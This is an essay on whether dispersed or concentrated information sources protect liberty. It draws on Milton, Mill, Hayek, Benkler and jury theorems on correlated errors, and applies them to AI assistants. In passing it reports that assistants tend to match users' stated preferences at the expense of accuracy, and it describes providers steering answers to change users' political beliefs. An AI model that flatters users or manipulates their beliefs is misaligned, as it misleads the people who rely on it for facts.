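# Dispersed and concentrated sources of information, and what they mean for liberty

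## What it means for information sources to be dispersed or concentrated

People learn most of what they know about public affairs from others. An information source is any person, outlet or system from which people learn about things they cannot observe themselves. An old argument, made in different forms by the economist Friedrich Hayek and the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, holds that people stay free when they have many such sources, and that whoever controls the only source can control the people who rely on it. The argument developed around the press and broadcasting. It now also applies to AI assistants, which are products built on large language models that answer questions in their own words, often after searching the web.

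Suppose a health ministry announces that hospital waiting times have fallen by a tenth. One reader checks three newspapers. The first prints the ministry's figure, the second reports that the ministry changed its counting method in the spring, and the third interviews a surgeon whose own waiting list has grown. The reader ends up less certain than she began, but she knows that the figure is disputed and roughly why. A second reader asks an assistant, which replies in one paragraph that waiting times fell by about a tenth, though part of the fall may reflect a new counting method. That may well be a better summary than any of the three articles, but he cannot tell from it that a surgeon disagreed, or whether anyone chose to leave her out.

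Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position: AI as Part of Self*, describe the same contrast between search engines and assistants. A search engine shows several sources and leaves the user to compare them, while an assistant searches, evaluates and synthesizes in a single step. Anyone can confirm this by looking at the two products. They also claim that users lose the ability to check what they read, but they base this mainly on older research about how people defer to automated systems.

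Information sources are dispersed when there are many of them, under separate control, and people can and do compare them. They are concentrated when there are few, or when there are many but a few people or organizations control them.

### The four layers

A fact passes through several stages, or layers, on its way to a reader. Someone finds it, for example by attending a ministry briefing or counting the patients on a list. A printer, broadcaster or broadband company carries it. Someone selects it, as an editor does when filling a front page or a search company does when ranking links. Finally, someone uses the selected facts to compose what the reader sees.

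The legal scholar Yochai Benkler gave a comparable list in *Political Freedom Part 1*, a chapter of his book *The Wealth of Networks* (2006). He argued that a democracy needs a way for anyone's situation to come to public attention, filters for relevance and credibility, and a way to combine scattered opinions. Benkler was tracing how citizens' views reach the state. The four layers instead follow information from the world to the reader, so carriage needs its own layer.

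A society's information sources can be dispersed at one layer and concentrated at the next. Many thousands of websites publish news and opinion, but Google had 91.05% of web search worldwide in October 2026, according to data from the measurement firm StatCounter cited in SearchLab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026). Google's share has been between about 90% and 93% in every year since 2010, according to MPG One's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)*, which averages StatCounter's monthly data. If Google changes its ranking, most people who search will see different pages, even if no website has closed. Concentration can also occur among the suppliers of news, as when dozens of newspapers print the same news agency's report.

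Google's ranking is a control point, a place in a layer where one decision changes what many people read or hear. Carriage also has control points. In *Individual Freedom*, another chapter of the book, Benkler discusses a router that Cisco, an equipment maker, described to cable companies in 1999. The router would let a cable company favour its own services by speeding up some traffic and slowing down the rest. Benkler knew of no systematic use of it, but in 2005 Canada's second-largest telecommunications company blocked its subscribers from a trade union's website.

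Benkler argues that the harm a control point does depends on how easily people can get around it and whether they can notice it. If a broadband company slowed a page, most customers would blame the website, and many had no other broadband company to switch to. He contrasts this with Amazon, which for a time in 1998 and 1999 took undisclosed payments from publishers for recommending their books. Customers were angry when they found out, but they could read reviews elsewhere and buy from a rival, and Amazon gave up the practice.

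### How an AI assistant produces an answer

An assistant does little fact-finding of its own. It mostly selects and composes information, and the companies behind it make choices at every stage.

The developer starts with training data, a very large body of text that includes web pages, books and computer code. It uses this text to train a model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next fragment of a passage. Each wrong guess leads to a small correction of the numbers, and after a huge number of corrections the model can produce fluent text on almost any subject. The model retains a pattern fitted to the whole body of text, so unlike a library, it usually cannot show which document a given statement came from.

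After this stage, a model continues passages but does not yet reliably answer questions. In post-training, which comes later, the developer shapes how the model answers. People write sample answers or rate the model's attempts, and other models may do some of the rating against written principles. Further training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Much of an assistant's tone and its handling of disputed subjects comes from post-training, so two companies could start from nearly the same text and end up with assistants that treat the ministry's figure quite differently.

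The remaining stages take place when someone uses the product. Before the user's message, the provider gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that users do not normally see. The provider can rewrite it in an afternoon, without retraining the model, and the change reaches everyone who uses that product. The next stage is retrieval, in which the assistant fetches documents to base its answer on. It turns the question about waiting times into search queries and loads passages from a few of the results into the model's input. If the search ranks the surgeon's interview fortieth, the answer will probably not draw on it.

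Finally, the model writes the answer a fragment at a time, drawing on both the retrieved passages and the patterns it learned in training. The text may come with links that show where some of the statements came from, but not what was left out at the earlier stages. An AI overview is an answer of this kind that a search engine places above its list of links.

AI assistants can mislead users without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits them with making hard subjects in medicine and science more accessible, but it also lists subtle errors that the models introduce, known as hallucinations, and a tendency to match a user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy. Steering, by contrast, means deliberately changing an assistant's answers to influence what users believe. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) quotes a warning about assistants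 that present every piece of information in the form most likely to alter a user's political opinions. A company could do this with post-training, the system prompt and retrieval, the same tools it ordinarily uses to improve its product.

### Sources, controllers and use

Counting sources is the easiest way to measure dispersion, but it can mislead because one owner may control many of them. In 2004 Sinclair Broadcasting owned sixty-two American television stations, which reached a quarter of the country's households. Benkler recounts in *Political Freedom Part 2* that Sinclair planned to clear the schedules of all sixty-two stations a week and a half before the presidential election to air a documentary attacking the Democratic candidate, John Kerry. It fired a reporter who called the programme propaganda.

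Even a count of controllers leaves out how many sources each person uses. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, the economist Andrea Prat shows why this matters with an imaginary country of 20 million people. Ten million of them get all their news from one television channel. Five million divide their time equally between a second channel and a newspaper, and the last five million divide theirs among that second channel, another newspaper and two online outlets. Conventional audience figures make the six outlets look evenly matched, because each has half the audience on its own platform. Prat instead proposes measuring each outlet's attention share, which is the fraction of a person's news time that goes to the outlet, averaged over the whole population.

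| Outlet | Audience | Share of its platform | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television channel 1 | 10 million | 50% | 50% |
| Television channel 2 | 10 million | 50% | 18.75% |
| Newspaper 1 | 5 million | 50% | 12.5% |
| Newspaper 2 | 5 million | 50% | 6.25% |
| Online outlet 1 | 5 million | 50% | 6.25% |
| Online outlet 2 | 5 million | 50% | 6.25% |

Suppose some fraction of voters are naive, and each naive voter follows one of their sources at random. An outlet can then swing at most that fraction multiplied by its attention share. If one voter in five is naive, the first channel could move up to 10% of the vote and the second up to 3.75%, although their audiences are the same size.

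Prat and Patrick Kennedy applied the measure to a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries, grouping outlets by owner. Older people, women, people on low incomes and people without a college education tended to use fewer sources. The survey did not record how long people spent with each source, so they had to assume that each person spent equal time with each source they used.

Attention share does not show whether each person consults one assistant or several. Suppose five rival companies each offer an assistant. If everyone consults all five equally, each assistant has an attention share of 20%. Each also has 20% if everyone consults only one and the population splits evenly among them, but then nobody sees two answers disagree. Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute draws this distinction elsewhere by comparing Alice, who can check one outlet against nine others,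 with Bob, who has only one. Competition among assistants can therefore disperse control across a country while leaving each user with a single source. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, a 2026 paper, raises the related worry that millions of people who consult a handful of models may absorb the same beliefs from them, but treats the size and direction of any such effect as unknown.

### Three senses of liberty

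Whether a single source makes people less free depends partly on what freedom is. The most familiar definition is the absence of interference, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty in a 1958 essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains it by the number of doors that other people leave open. A government that jams foreign radio closes one of those doors. Deceit plausibly counts as interference too. Pettit argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that misleading people about an option hinders their choice much as removing it would. But someone who controls the only source and reports honestly does not interfere with anyone.

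A fable of Benkler's shows how much this sense can miss. A people called the Blues work all day and gather each evening in a tent, where they elect one storyteller by majority vote. Anyone is allowed to tell a story at noon, but nobody would stop to listen. No one has interfered with the Blues, yet they may hear hardly more variety than their neighbours the Reds, whose only storyteller inherits the post. An assistant could produce much the same result if most people simply preferred it to newspapers.

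Non-domination is a more demanding idea of freedom, which requires that no one be subject to another's unchecked power, even when that power goes unused. Pettit, its leading modern defender, adds a doorkeeper to Berlin's picture of freedom as open doors. If someone can shut the doors at will, people pass through only with that person's permission. The standard example is a slave who remains unfree even though a kindly master never gives an order. On this view it matters that a provider could rewrite the answer about waiting times with impunity, whether or not it ever does. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies this argument to advertising and social media algorithms, whose owners can shape what users think while users have little power over them. His examples do not include assistants, but the same reasoning applies wherever users are similarly dependent.

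Critics reply that non-domination is just security against interference. If they are right, the question about a dominant assistant is how likely its provider is to abuse its position, and a good record counts for a lot. Republicans, as defenders of non-domination call themselves, answer that a provider with arbitrary power over people dominates them even if it is unlikely to abuse that power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives two remedies, which are to curb the arbitrary power or to reduce people's dependence on whoever holds it. Dispersed sources reduce dependence. Rules might curb the power, although republicans disagree about which rules suffice. Some would accept effective constraints that everyone knows, while others want the people affected to have a share in control.

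The last sense is the capacity to form one's own beliefs, which belongs to the tradition of positive liberty, or self-mastery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Christman holds that this freedom depends on whether people form their desires by reflecting on the available options or through pressure, manipulation or ignorance. T. M. Scanlon applied a similar idea to speech. In MIT OpenCourseWare's summary, an autonomous person must regard herself as sovereign in deciding what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes the resulting objection to a state that screens in advance which arguments its citizens may consider. Although a company whose assistant leaves out the surgeon is not a censor, the reader is missing a reason he might have weighed, even if the omission was an accident.

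Berlin distrusted positive liberty because rulers could claim to know people's true interests and coerce them in the name of freedom. Christman's version leaves less room for this because it concerns how people form their aims, whatever those aims are. By the same reasoning, an assistant that manipulated its users into true beliefs would not make them freer.

Benkler ties this kind of freedom to the number of channels by imagining a house with a single cable to the outside world. If the cable company manipulates what comes through, it largely determines the decisions of the people inside. If the house has dozens of cables and the residents know how each company manages its own, even choosing a manipulated one can be a free act. But Benkler argues that once people have an adequate range of real alternatives, more options don't necessarily make them more autonomous, and a mass of stories that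 nobody has time to sort can make it harder to live by one's own choices. People rely on editors, search engines and now assistants in large part because of this difficulty.

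## Why philosophers and judges have held that many sources protect liberty

Some defenders of many sources hoped that rival sources would correct one another, so that people would come to believe what is true. Others hoped only that rivalry would stop any one person or body from deciding what everybody believes. The first aim is much more ambitious. If a country's newspapers all blame an epidemic on the wrong cause, each for its own reasons, nobody controls what people believe, but they are still misled about the disease. The classic authors seldom separated these aims, but their arguments are easier to judge when each aim is considered on its own.

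### Licensers, judges and the search for truth

In 1643 the English Parliament forbade printers to publish a book until an official licenser had approved it. A year later the poet John Milton urged Parliament to reconsider in *Areopagitica*. He argued that if bad books corrupt their readers, they will corrupt the licensers first, unless the licensers are infallible. Parliament would struggle to find even good licensers, because able people would avoid the tedium of reading every manuscript and leave the job to the ignorant or venal. A licenser with excellent judgement would still be commissioned to approve only "what is vulgarly received already", meaning what is commonly accepted. Milton concluded that licensing would block unfamiliar truths but would not reliably block errors, since a weekly sheet attacking Parliament was still circulating despite the order.

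Milton also worried about readers. He describes a rich man who finds religion too complicated and hands it over to a respected clergyman, as a merchant might leave business to an agent. The clergyman dines and sleeps at the man's house, and when he leaves in the morning, the man is left without his religion. Milton calls anyone who believes a thing only because his pastor says so "a heretic in the truth", even if the pastor is right. A better licenser would not solve this problem, because people would still not be forming their own beliefs.

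Solomon's *History Speaks* treats Milton's pamphlet as a classic argument for a marketplace of ideas, and quotes its best-known question: "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" Milton's case against licensers does not need the premise that truth always wins open debates. Even if false views won half of them, it would still be foolish to let a fallible official cancel them. The premise is also hard to test, because a believer can explain away any defeat by saying that the debate wasn't really free and open.

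Milton didn't apply his reasoning consistently. The study guide LitCharts quotes his refusal to tolerate "popery". His premises don't support this exception for Catholics, because a licenser who can be wrong about a Protestant book can also be wrong about a Catholic one. According to the free-speech group FIRE, by 1649 his work for the government included censoring books before publication. Some scholars think he undermined the censorship by doing the job badly, but the records make that hard to prove.

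John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the fallibility argument a more careful form. Anyone who silences an opinion because it is false must be certain that it is false, and nobody is entitled to that certainty because nobody is infallible. Critics could object that governments already act on uncertain beliefs when they collect taxes and fight wars, so they may also suppress a doctrine they have good reason to think harmful. Mill answered that people are justified in acting on a belief only if they leave everyone free to disprove it. A government that bans criticism of a belief removes its own grounds for confidence in it. He added that a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth, and that people who never hear their beliefs contested forget the reasons for them.

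Mill was much less hopeful than Milton that truth would win, and his view is easier to believe. He called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution, and noted that rulers had put down the Reformation many times before Luther. He thought truth's one advantage is that people can rediscover it, perhaps centuries later, when circumstances happen to favour it.

Mill wanted the state to make parents educate their children, and to pay the fees of those who could not afford them. But he thought that state schools, if they existed at all, should be one experiment among many competing ones. A single system would mould everyone to the pattern that suited the dominant power, and the better it worked, the more control it would have over people's minds. He would have let the state set examinations, provided that on disputed subjects they tested only whether pupils knew who held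 which opinion and why. He accepted state funding but objected to the state controlling what children learn. The same distinction applies to publicly funded newspapers and broadcasters.

American judges have relied on the same idea in their rulings. In the early 1940s the Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers. Its by-laws forbade members to sell news to outsiders and made it hard for members' competitors to join. After the *Chicago Sun*, a new rival to the *Chicago Tribune*, failed to gain membership, the government sued under the antitrust laws. Judge Learned Hand ruled against the Associated Press in 1943. He wrote that the First Amendment presupposes that "right conclusions are more likely to be gathered out of a multitude of tongues" than through any authoritative selection. He conceded that many people would always think this folly, but said the country had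 staked everything on it.

The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the First Amendment assumes that the public's welfare depends on "the widest possible dissemination of information from diverse and antagonistic sources". He also wrote that freedom to publish does not include freedom to combine to keep others from publishing. This second point is about power, while Hand's theory was about reaching right conclusions, so Black's point would hold even if the *Sun*'s stories were all wrong.

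The remedy let the *Sun* print the same agency reports as the *Tribune*, so Chicago gained a second editor with opposed politics but no additional reporter at the scene. The work of selecting and composing the news became more dispersed, while more newspapers came to depend on one supplier to find the facts. Hand's multitude of tongues would find the truth only if they did not all repeat one agency's mistake, a condition that mathematicians have made exact in jury theorems. Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, said that the Associated Press had rivals, and that a court that told it whom to serve might be taking the first step towards shackling the press.

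The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Political Tensions and the Democratic Press* describes how three national television networks came to dominate American news in the second half of the twentieth century. They depended on advertising and needed broad audiences, so each had reason to stay within a widely shared view of the facts, and public debate became stiflingly uniform. Much government policy reinforced that consensus, though Congress also passed rules that dispersed the ownership of media outlets. As separate companies competing fiercely for viewers, the networks were diverse sources, but they were hardly antagonistic.

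### A press with no capital city

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French magistrate who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, cared more about how much power newspapers had than about whether they were right. In the first volume of *Democracy in America* (1835), he observed that nearly all the power of the French press was concentrated in one city and held there by a few people. He thought such a press could have almost unlimited influence over a nation.

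America had neither kind of concentration. No city dominated the country, printers needed no licence, and a newspaper could survive on few subscribers, so almost every small town had one. These scattered editors could not easily agree on a common position, and no single paper could start a movement strong enough to overturn a government. Americans told Tocqueville that the way to weaken the influence of newspapers was to multiply them. He was surprised that European governments, which feared the press, had not tried this.

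Tocqueville had a low opinion of American journalists, and wrote that he valued a free press more for the evils it prevents than for the good it does. He was arguing against domination, and made hardly any claim about truth.

Tocqueville saw two limits to the protection that having many newspapers offers. If many of them take the same line, he warned, their influence becomes almost irresistible over time, because readers hear the same thing from every side. He also wrote that he knew of no country with less independence of mind than America. A writer there who went beyond the opinions the majority accepted kept his legal rights but lost his friends and his career. Scattered ownership of newspapers had done little to prevent this, because the pressure came from readers.

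### Hayek on a single controller

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) considered what happens when one authority controls everything, a situation Tocqueville's Americans had escaped. He wrote the book in wartime England, after spending the first half of his adult life in Austria. He argued against central economic planning, and in a chapter called "The End of Truth" he asked how planning would affect people's beliefs.

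Hayek's argument begins with planners, who must constantly weigh one need against another even though no free society has an agreed scale for doing so. They therefore make up the values as they go along, and then have to justify each decision to the people whose effort the plan requires. Their justifications include claims about cause and effect, which become official doctrine. Doubting these claims is then as dangerous as doubting the plan's goals. Hayek quotes the British socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who reported that in Soviet enterprises any public doubt about whether a plan would succeed counted as disloyalty. Control spreads in this way from politics to history and law, and then to physics, statistics and even chess. Officials decide whether to release information based only on how it will affect people's loyalty.

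In the middle of this account is an argument that does not depend on planning at all. Hayek did not think that propaganda, or any of its techniques, was peculiar to dictatorships. He thought that its effect under a single controller was "different not only in magnitude but in kind" from its effect when competing agencies produce it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Independent agencies that compete with each other try to persuade people of different things.
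2. If one authority effectively controls all the sources of current information, they all push people in the same direction.
3. Even the most intelligent and independent people cannot entirely escape that influence if they spend a long time cut off from other sources.
4. The authority can therefore do more than persuade people of this or that. It can mould their minds in any direction it chooses.

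Hayek doesn't explain why the difference is one of kind, but an example makes it plausible. Suppose a government is buying up a country's ten newspapers and using them to deny a famine. Each of the first nine purchases lets it reach more people, but anyone who picks up a remaining paper still learns that somebody disputes the official story. Once it buys the tenth, readers can no longer use disagreement as a sign that something is wrong, because the papers all agree whether a report is true or false.

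In practice, the threshold is less sharp than this suggests. A tenth newspaper that sells five hundred copies in one district does little for the rest of the country unless its readers pass on what they learn. A government that controls nine popular papers may have most of the power of one that controls all ten. Hayek's word "effectively" allows for this.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises. People who cannot entirely escape an influence may still resist much of it, because they can compare what they are told with their own experience. A hungry family, for example, knows that it has not eaten, whatever a ministry says. Economists who later studied German radio under the Nazis found that its effect varied with what listeners already believed. The premises support the narrower but still alarming conclusion that people under a single controller lose the means of checking what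 it tells them about anything they cannot observe for themselves.

The third premise applies only when people are cut off from other sources for a long time. A dictatorship cuts them off by force, but readers of a popular newspaper and users of an AI assistant can consult other sources whenever they like. Hayek's argument therefore applies to the newspaper or the assistant only to the extent that people stop consulting others.

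Hayek then turned to an objection he had heard from intellectuals sympathetic to planning. They said that ordinary people do not think freely now, because advertising, propaganda and the example of the upper classes already form their opinions. Since something will shape people's minds in any case, they asked, why not shape them deliberately and in a good direction?

Hayek agreed with the objectors that most people rarely think independently, take their views on most questions ready-made, and would be as content with one set of beliefs as with another. The objectors concluded that it would not matter if everyone followed the same person. Hayek replied that even if most people follow somebody's lead under any system, it can make a great difference whether they all follow the same lead. The objectors' mistake is closely related to what logicians call a quantifier shift, such as inferring from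 the fact that every child has a mother that one woman is the mother of every child.

This is a good reply. The defence of dispersed sources can hold even if most readers turn out to be lazy or credulous, but it requires the leaders they follow to differ. If those leaders all hold the same opinions, as the three American networks nearly did, much of the benefit of having separate sources is lost even without a merger.

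Hayek went on to argue that knowledge grows through exchange between people who know different things. He thought intellectual freedom was effective so long as "any cause or idea may be argued by somebody", because there would then always be a few people who questioned the prevailing ideas and tested new ones. Nobody can say in advance which view will turn out to help, and anyone who tries to direct the process confines it to the ideas available now. Here Hayek has moved to the claim about truth. He shares Mill's premise that people are fallible and adds that even a censor who was right about every question of the day would not know which heresy would be needed for the next discovery.

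The weakest part of the chapter is the link to planning. After 1945 Britain nationalized its coal mines and railways, and for some years the BBC had a monopoly of domestic broadcasting, yet opposition newspapers went on attacking the government. Hayek had said that the outcome was not inevitable, so this does not refute him outright, but it suggests that a state can plan a good deal without controlling what people hear. It does not affect his argument about a single controller, which concerns what such a controller could do, however it came to power.

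### Who pays and who carries

Hayek's controller has to gain control of every source of information. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman argued that a government that owns the economy already has that control. Spreading an idea costs money. Where wealth is in many private hands, a dissenter needs to convince only a few wealthy people to fund him, and they need not agree with him if they think his magazine will sell. Where the state owns everything, he must persuade the officials he wants to attack to sell him paper, print his pamphlet and rent him a hall. Friedman added that even a socialist government willing to fund its critics would soon have more applicants than money, and would have to choose among them.

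*Liberty of the Press under Socialism* (Evers, 1989) describes how governments have controlled the press through ownership and financial pressure. Communist Hungary never set up a formal censorship office, and Romania abolished its own in 1977, but both governments controlled the press because they owned the printing presses and the paper. Private ownership alone does not keep the press free. In some Latin American countries, governments forced privately owned newspapers to comply by withdrawing official advertising and having banks call in the newspapers' loans.

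Friedman's own examples show how much liberty depends on having many separate patrons. He blamed the BBC's monopoly for keeping Winston Churchill off the radio for most of the 1930s, which is an exaggeration, since Churchill did make a few broadcasts. He also discussed the Hollywood blacklist, under which film studios agreed not to employ suspected communists. He considered it a success for the market because producers who wanted good scripts kept buying them from blacklisted writers under false names, and the agreement eventually collapsed. But competing owners can act together for a long time if they all fear the same thing. The blacklist lasted for more than a decade, and the writers lost public credit for their work and most of their income.

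George Orwell raised a more general difficulty when he reviewed Hayek's book in 1944. He agreed that collectivism could give a small group terrible power. But he wrote that "the trouble with competitions is that somebody wins them", and he thought that free capitalism led in practice to monopoly. If he was right, sources will not stay dispersed without help, and that help will probably have to come from the government they are supposed to restrain. The government intervened in this way in *Associated Press v. United States*, which troubled Roberts.

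In *Technologies of Freedom* (1983), Ithiel de Sola Pool wrote that freedom does better when the means of communication are dispersed, decentralized and easily available, as printing presses and microcomputers are. He thought central control was more likely when they are concentrated, monopolized and scarce, as great networks are. He was describing a tendency, and his subject was the means of communication, which belong mainly to the layer that carries information. He did not think that technology determines the outcome. *Ithiel de Sola Pool's "Technologies of Freedom" Turns 30* (2013) quotes his view that computer networks need be no less free than the printing press, and that "only political errors might make them so".

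Pool's remedy, as Nadel (1984) explains in *Electrifying the First Amendment*, was to let any medium choose its own content unless it had a monopoly. A monopoly would have to carry everyone's messages, as the telephone company does, and give up control over their content. Pool also accepted that the law might make carriers connect with each other, and he insisted that nobody should use a bottleneck to extend control. The rule is attractive because it doesn't require breaking up the monopoly. It is harder to apply to a business whose product is the selection itself, because an editor who has to print everything can no longer select.

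Nadel's main criticism was that Pool worried too much about government and too little about owners. If censorship is the evil, he asked, why not protect people from private censors too? His example was the film *Mr. Smith Goes to Washington*, in which a political boss uses the newspapers he controls to turn the public against an honest senator. In his view, the framers of the First Amendment had not foreseen that economies of scale would give a few large firms such power. Pool saw some of this. He admitted that large organizations now did most publishing, and he thought that newspapers with a local monopoly had escaped regulation only because they ran columnists with different views and seldom refused an advertisement. But this tolerance depends on the owner's good sense, so a republican of Pettit's school would say that readers were still at the owner's mercy.

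Another doubt is whether cheap communication leads to dispersed audiences. Neuman (1991), in *The Future of the Mass Audience*, reconstructs a hope that Pool did not live to work out fully. Pool hoped that the mass media would prove a brief anomaly, and that computer networks would let people discuss public affairs with one another again, as they had before a few large organizations addressed everyone at once. Neuman shared some of this hope, but his five-year study led him to expect only a modest break-up of the mass audience. Popular material is expensive to produce and promote, which favors firms that can spread the cost over millions of people. Google's share of web search suggests that audiences can also concentrate on a network that anyone may join.

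### Printing presses and witch-hunts

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari rejects as naive the idea, shared by Milton, Mill and Hand, that the free flow of information leads people to the truth. His main evidence is the history of the printing press. Copernicus's book on the motions of the planets was printed in a few hundred copies in 1543 and did not sell out. In *The Hammer of Witches*, the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer told readers that a satanic conspiracy was at work among their neighbours. His book appeared in the 1480s and went through many editions. Harari estimates that the European witch-hunts killed between 40,000 and 50,000 people. He argues that an open market in information can reward outrage over accuracy. In his account, science advanced because academies and journals gave people a reason to expose mistakes, and printing alone would not have been enough.

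Printing can't be the whole explanation for the witch-hunts, since the worst of them came between about 1560 and 1630, generations after Kramer wrote. But Harari needs only to show that free circulation did not stop them, and it didn't. One of the more effective corrections came from the Spanish Inquisition, a very concentrated authority. After one of its inquisitors investigated accusations in the Basque country and found no evidence of witchcraft, it issued rules in 1614 that nearly ended executions for witchcraft in Spain. Local courts in the politically divided German lands went on burning people for decades.

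This seriously weakens the claim that rivalry finds truth. Milton asked who ever knew truth to lose to falsehood in an open encounter, and here it did lose, for a century or two. Mill's version holds up better because he expected truth to lose often and recover slowly, but tens of thousands of people died during that slow recovery. The evidence leaves a narrower claim, that rival sources tend to correct each other when something rewards people for finding errors and readers care enough to compare.

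The claim that rivalry between sources prevents any one of them from dominating mostly holds for the witch trials. Nobody controlled all of Europe's presses, so the believers in witchcraft could not silence the doubters. The physician Johann Weyer published a long attack on the trials in 1563. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who had heard the confessions of condemned women, published another anonymously in a Protestant town. If a single licenser had controlled publishing throughout Germany, and Kramer's admirers had held the post, neither book would probably have been published. Harari would probably accept this, since he describes dictatorship as a system that gathers information at one centre and has no good way of correcting the centre's errors.

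Preventing anyone from controlling opinion is still a limited achievement. Having no single master did not help the people whom the courts burned. Dispersed sources also cannot guarantee their own survival. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, Germany had about 4,700 newspapers when Hitler took power in 1933, and the Nazis controlled less than 3% of them. The others had not kept the Nazis out of office, and the new government soon banned or took over a great many of them, evidently because it thought them worth silencing.

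## Why many sources help only if their errors are independent

A reader who checks eleven newspapers learns much less if all eleven took the story from one news agency than if each had reported it independently. The starting point for calculating the difference is a theorem about juries that the French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785.

Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and one voter's mistake does not make anyone else's more likely. Condorcet's theorem is that the majority's accuracy then rises toward certainty as the group grows. The voters could also be newspapers, with a reader who believes whatever most of them report.

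Take p = 0.6. A majority of three is right if all three voters are right, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The total is about 0.65. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, give the general formula, which adds up a term of this kind for every possible majority:

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from (n + 1)/2 to n

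Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i voters out of n. A majority of 11 is right about 0.75 of the time, and a majority of 101 about 0.98. Individual voters are equally accurate in both groups. About 40 of the 101 are wrong on a typical question, but 51 or more are rarely wrong at once.

### When sources share a mistake

Correlated errors are mistakes that several sources make together because they share inputs, methods or owners. Suppose there is a news agency that is also right 60% of the time. With probability c, everyone repeats the agency's answer, and otherwise they all judge for themselves. The majority's accuracy is then 0.6c + (1 − c) × P(n, 0.6). If c is 0.5, a group of 101 is right about 79% of the time instead of 98%. Even an infinitely large group would reach only 80%, because on half the questions everyone repeats the same source.

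People do not usually all copy at the same moment. In a model that Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced in 1989, each voter separately follows an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise relies on their own judgement. If the agency is the leader and each person copies it half the time, the results look like this:

| Group size | All independent | Everyone copies together, half the time | Each person copies separately, half the time |
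|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

When each person separately decides whether to copy the agency, and does so half the time, a group of 101 does no better than one person. On any question where the agency is wrong, about half the group repeats its mistake and some of the rest make the same mistake unaided, so only about 30% are right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a limiting case in which voters simply follow one source, and their collective decision reproduces it. In this example, copying the agency half the time is enough to produce the same result. A large crowd can reliably outvote the agency's mistakes only if each person copies it less than about one time in six.

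The correlation between two people's votes is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match, but on its own it can be a misleading measure of the problem. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if each person copies separately with probability π, and the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation is π². In the table, the correlation is therefore 0.25 when people copy separately and 0.5 when they copy together, yet the large group with the lower correlation does much worse. In another model, Kaniovski (2008) found that adding members to a jury whose votes are positively correlated can make it less accurate up to a certain size and more accurate after that.

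The loss is easier to summarize when sources give estimates, such as the size of a crowd at a demonstration. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose n sources are equally accurate, the errors of each have variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ), while m independent sources would have an average with variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

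m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 sources whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, the effective number of independent sources is 100/20.8, or about 5. For a thousand such sources it is still about 5, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Someone who already has the first hundred would learn more from one equally accurate outlet that made its own count than from nine hundred more of the same kind.

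### Free speech and opposite mistakes

Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, connected these results to free speech. Votes don't have to be fully independent for a majority to do well, if the correlations between them are low on average. Free speech can help keep those correlations low by exposing people to different information and arguments.

Arrhenius and Markström state a theorem, published by Ladha in 1992, that the majority is right with probability at least d²/(V + d²), where d is the amount by which the expected number of correct votes exceeds half the total, and V is the variance of the number of correct votes. Positive correlation between votes increases V, which lowers the guarantee. For a very large group whose members are each right 0.6 of the time, the guaranteed accuracy is about 0.81 if the correlation is 0.01, but only 0.17 if it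 is 0.2. The true accuracy can be far higher, because the theorem uses only the correlations between pairs. The guarantee here is better than a single voter's accuracy only if the correlation is below about 0.03. The theorem does not establish that free speech will bring correlations that low, and America's three television networks mostly did not disagree with one another even though they were legally free to do so.

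Errors can also be negatively correlated, so that one source tends to be right where another is wrong. Arrhenius and Markström describe an extreme case, which can be illustrated with five newspapers. Suppose exactly three of the five are right on every question, but a different three each time. Each paper is right 60% of the time, yet the majority is always right. If the papers' errors were independent, the majority would be right about 68% of the time. This gives some support to Justice Black's preference for sources that are "antagonistic" as well as diverse, since a government paper and an opposition paper are unlikely to make the same flattering mistake about a minister. But they may well make the same mistake about a foreign country that both dislike.

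### Sharing the same evidence

People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and keeps them apart so they can't influence one another. If the published evidence makes the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will give the same wrong answer. The advisers may also err together because they share a mistaken theory, or even because the weather has given them headaches.

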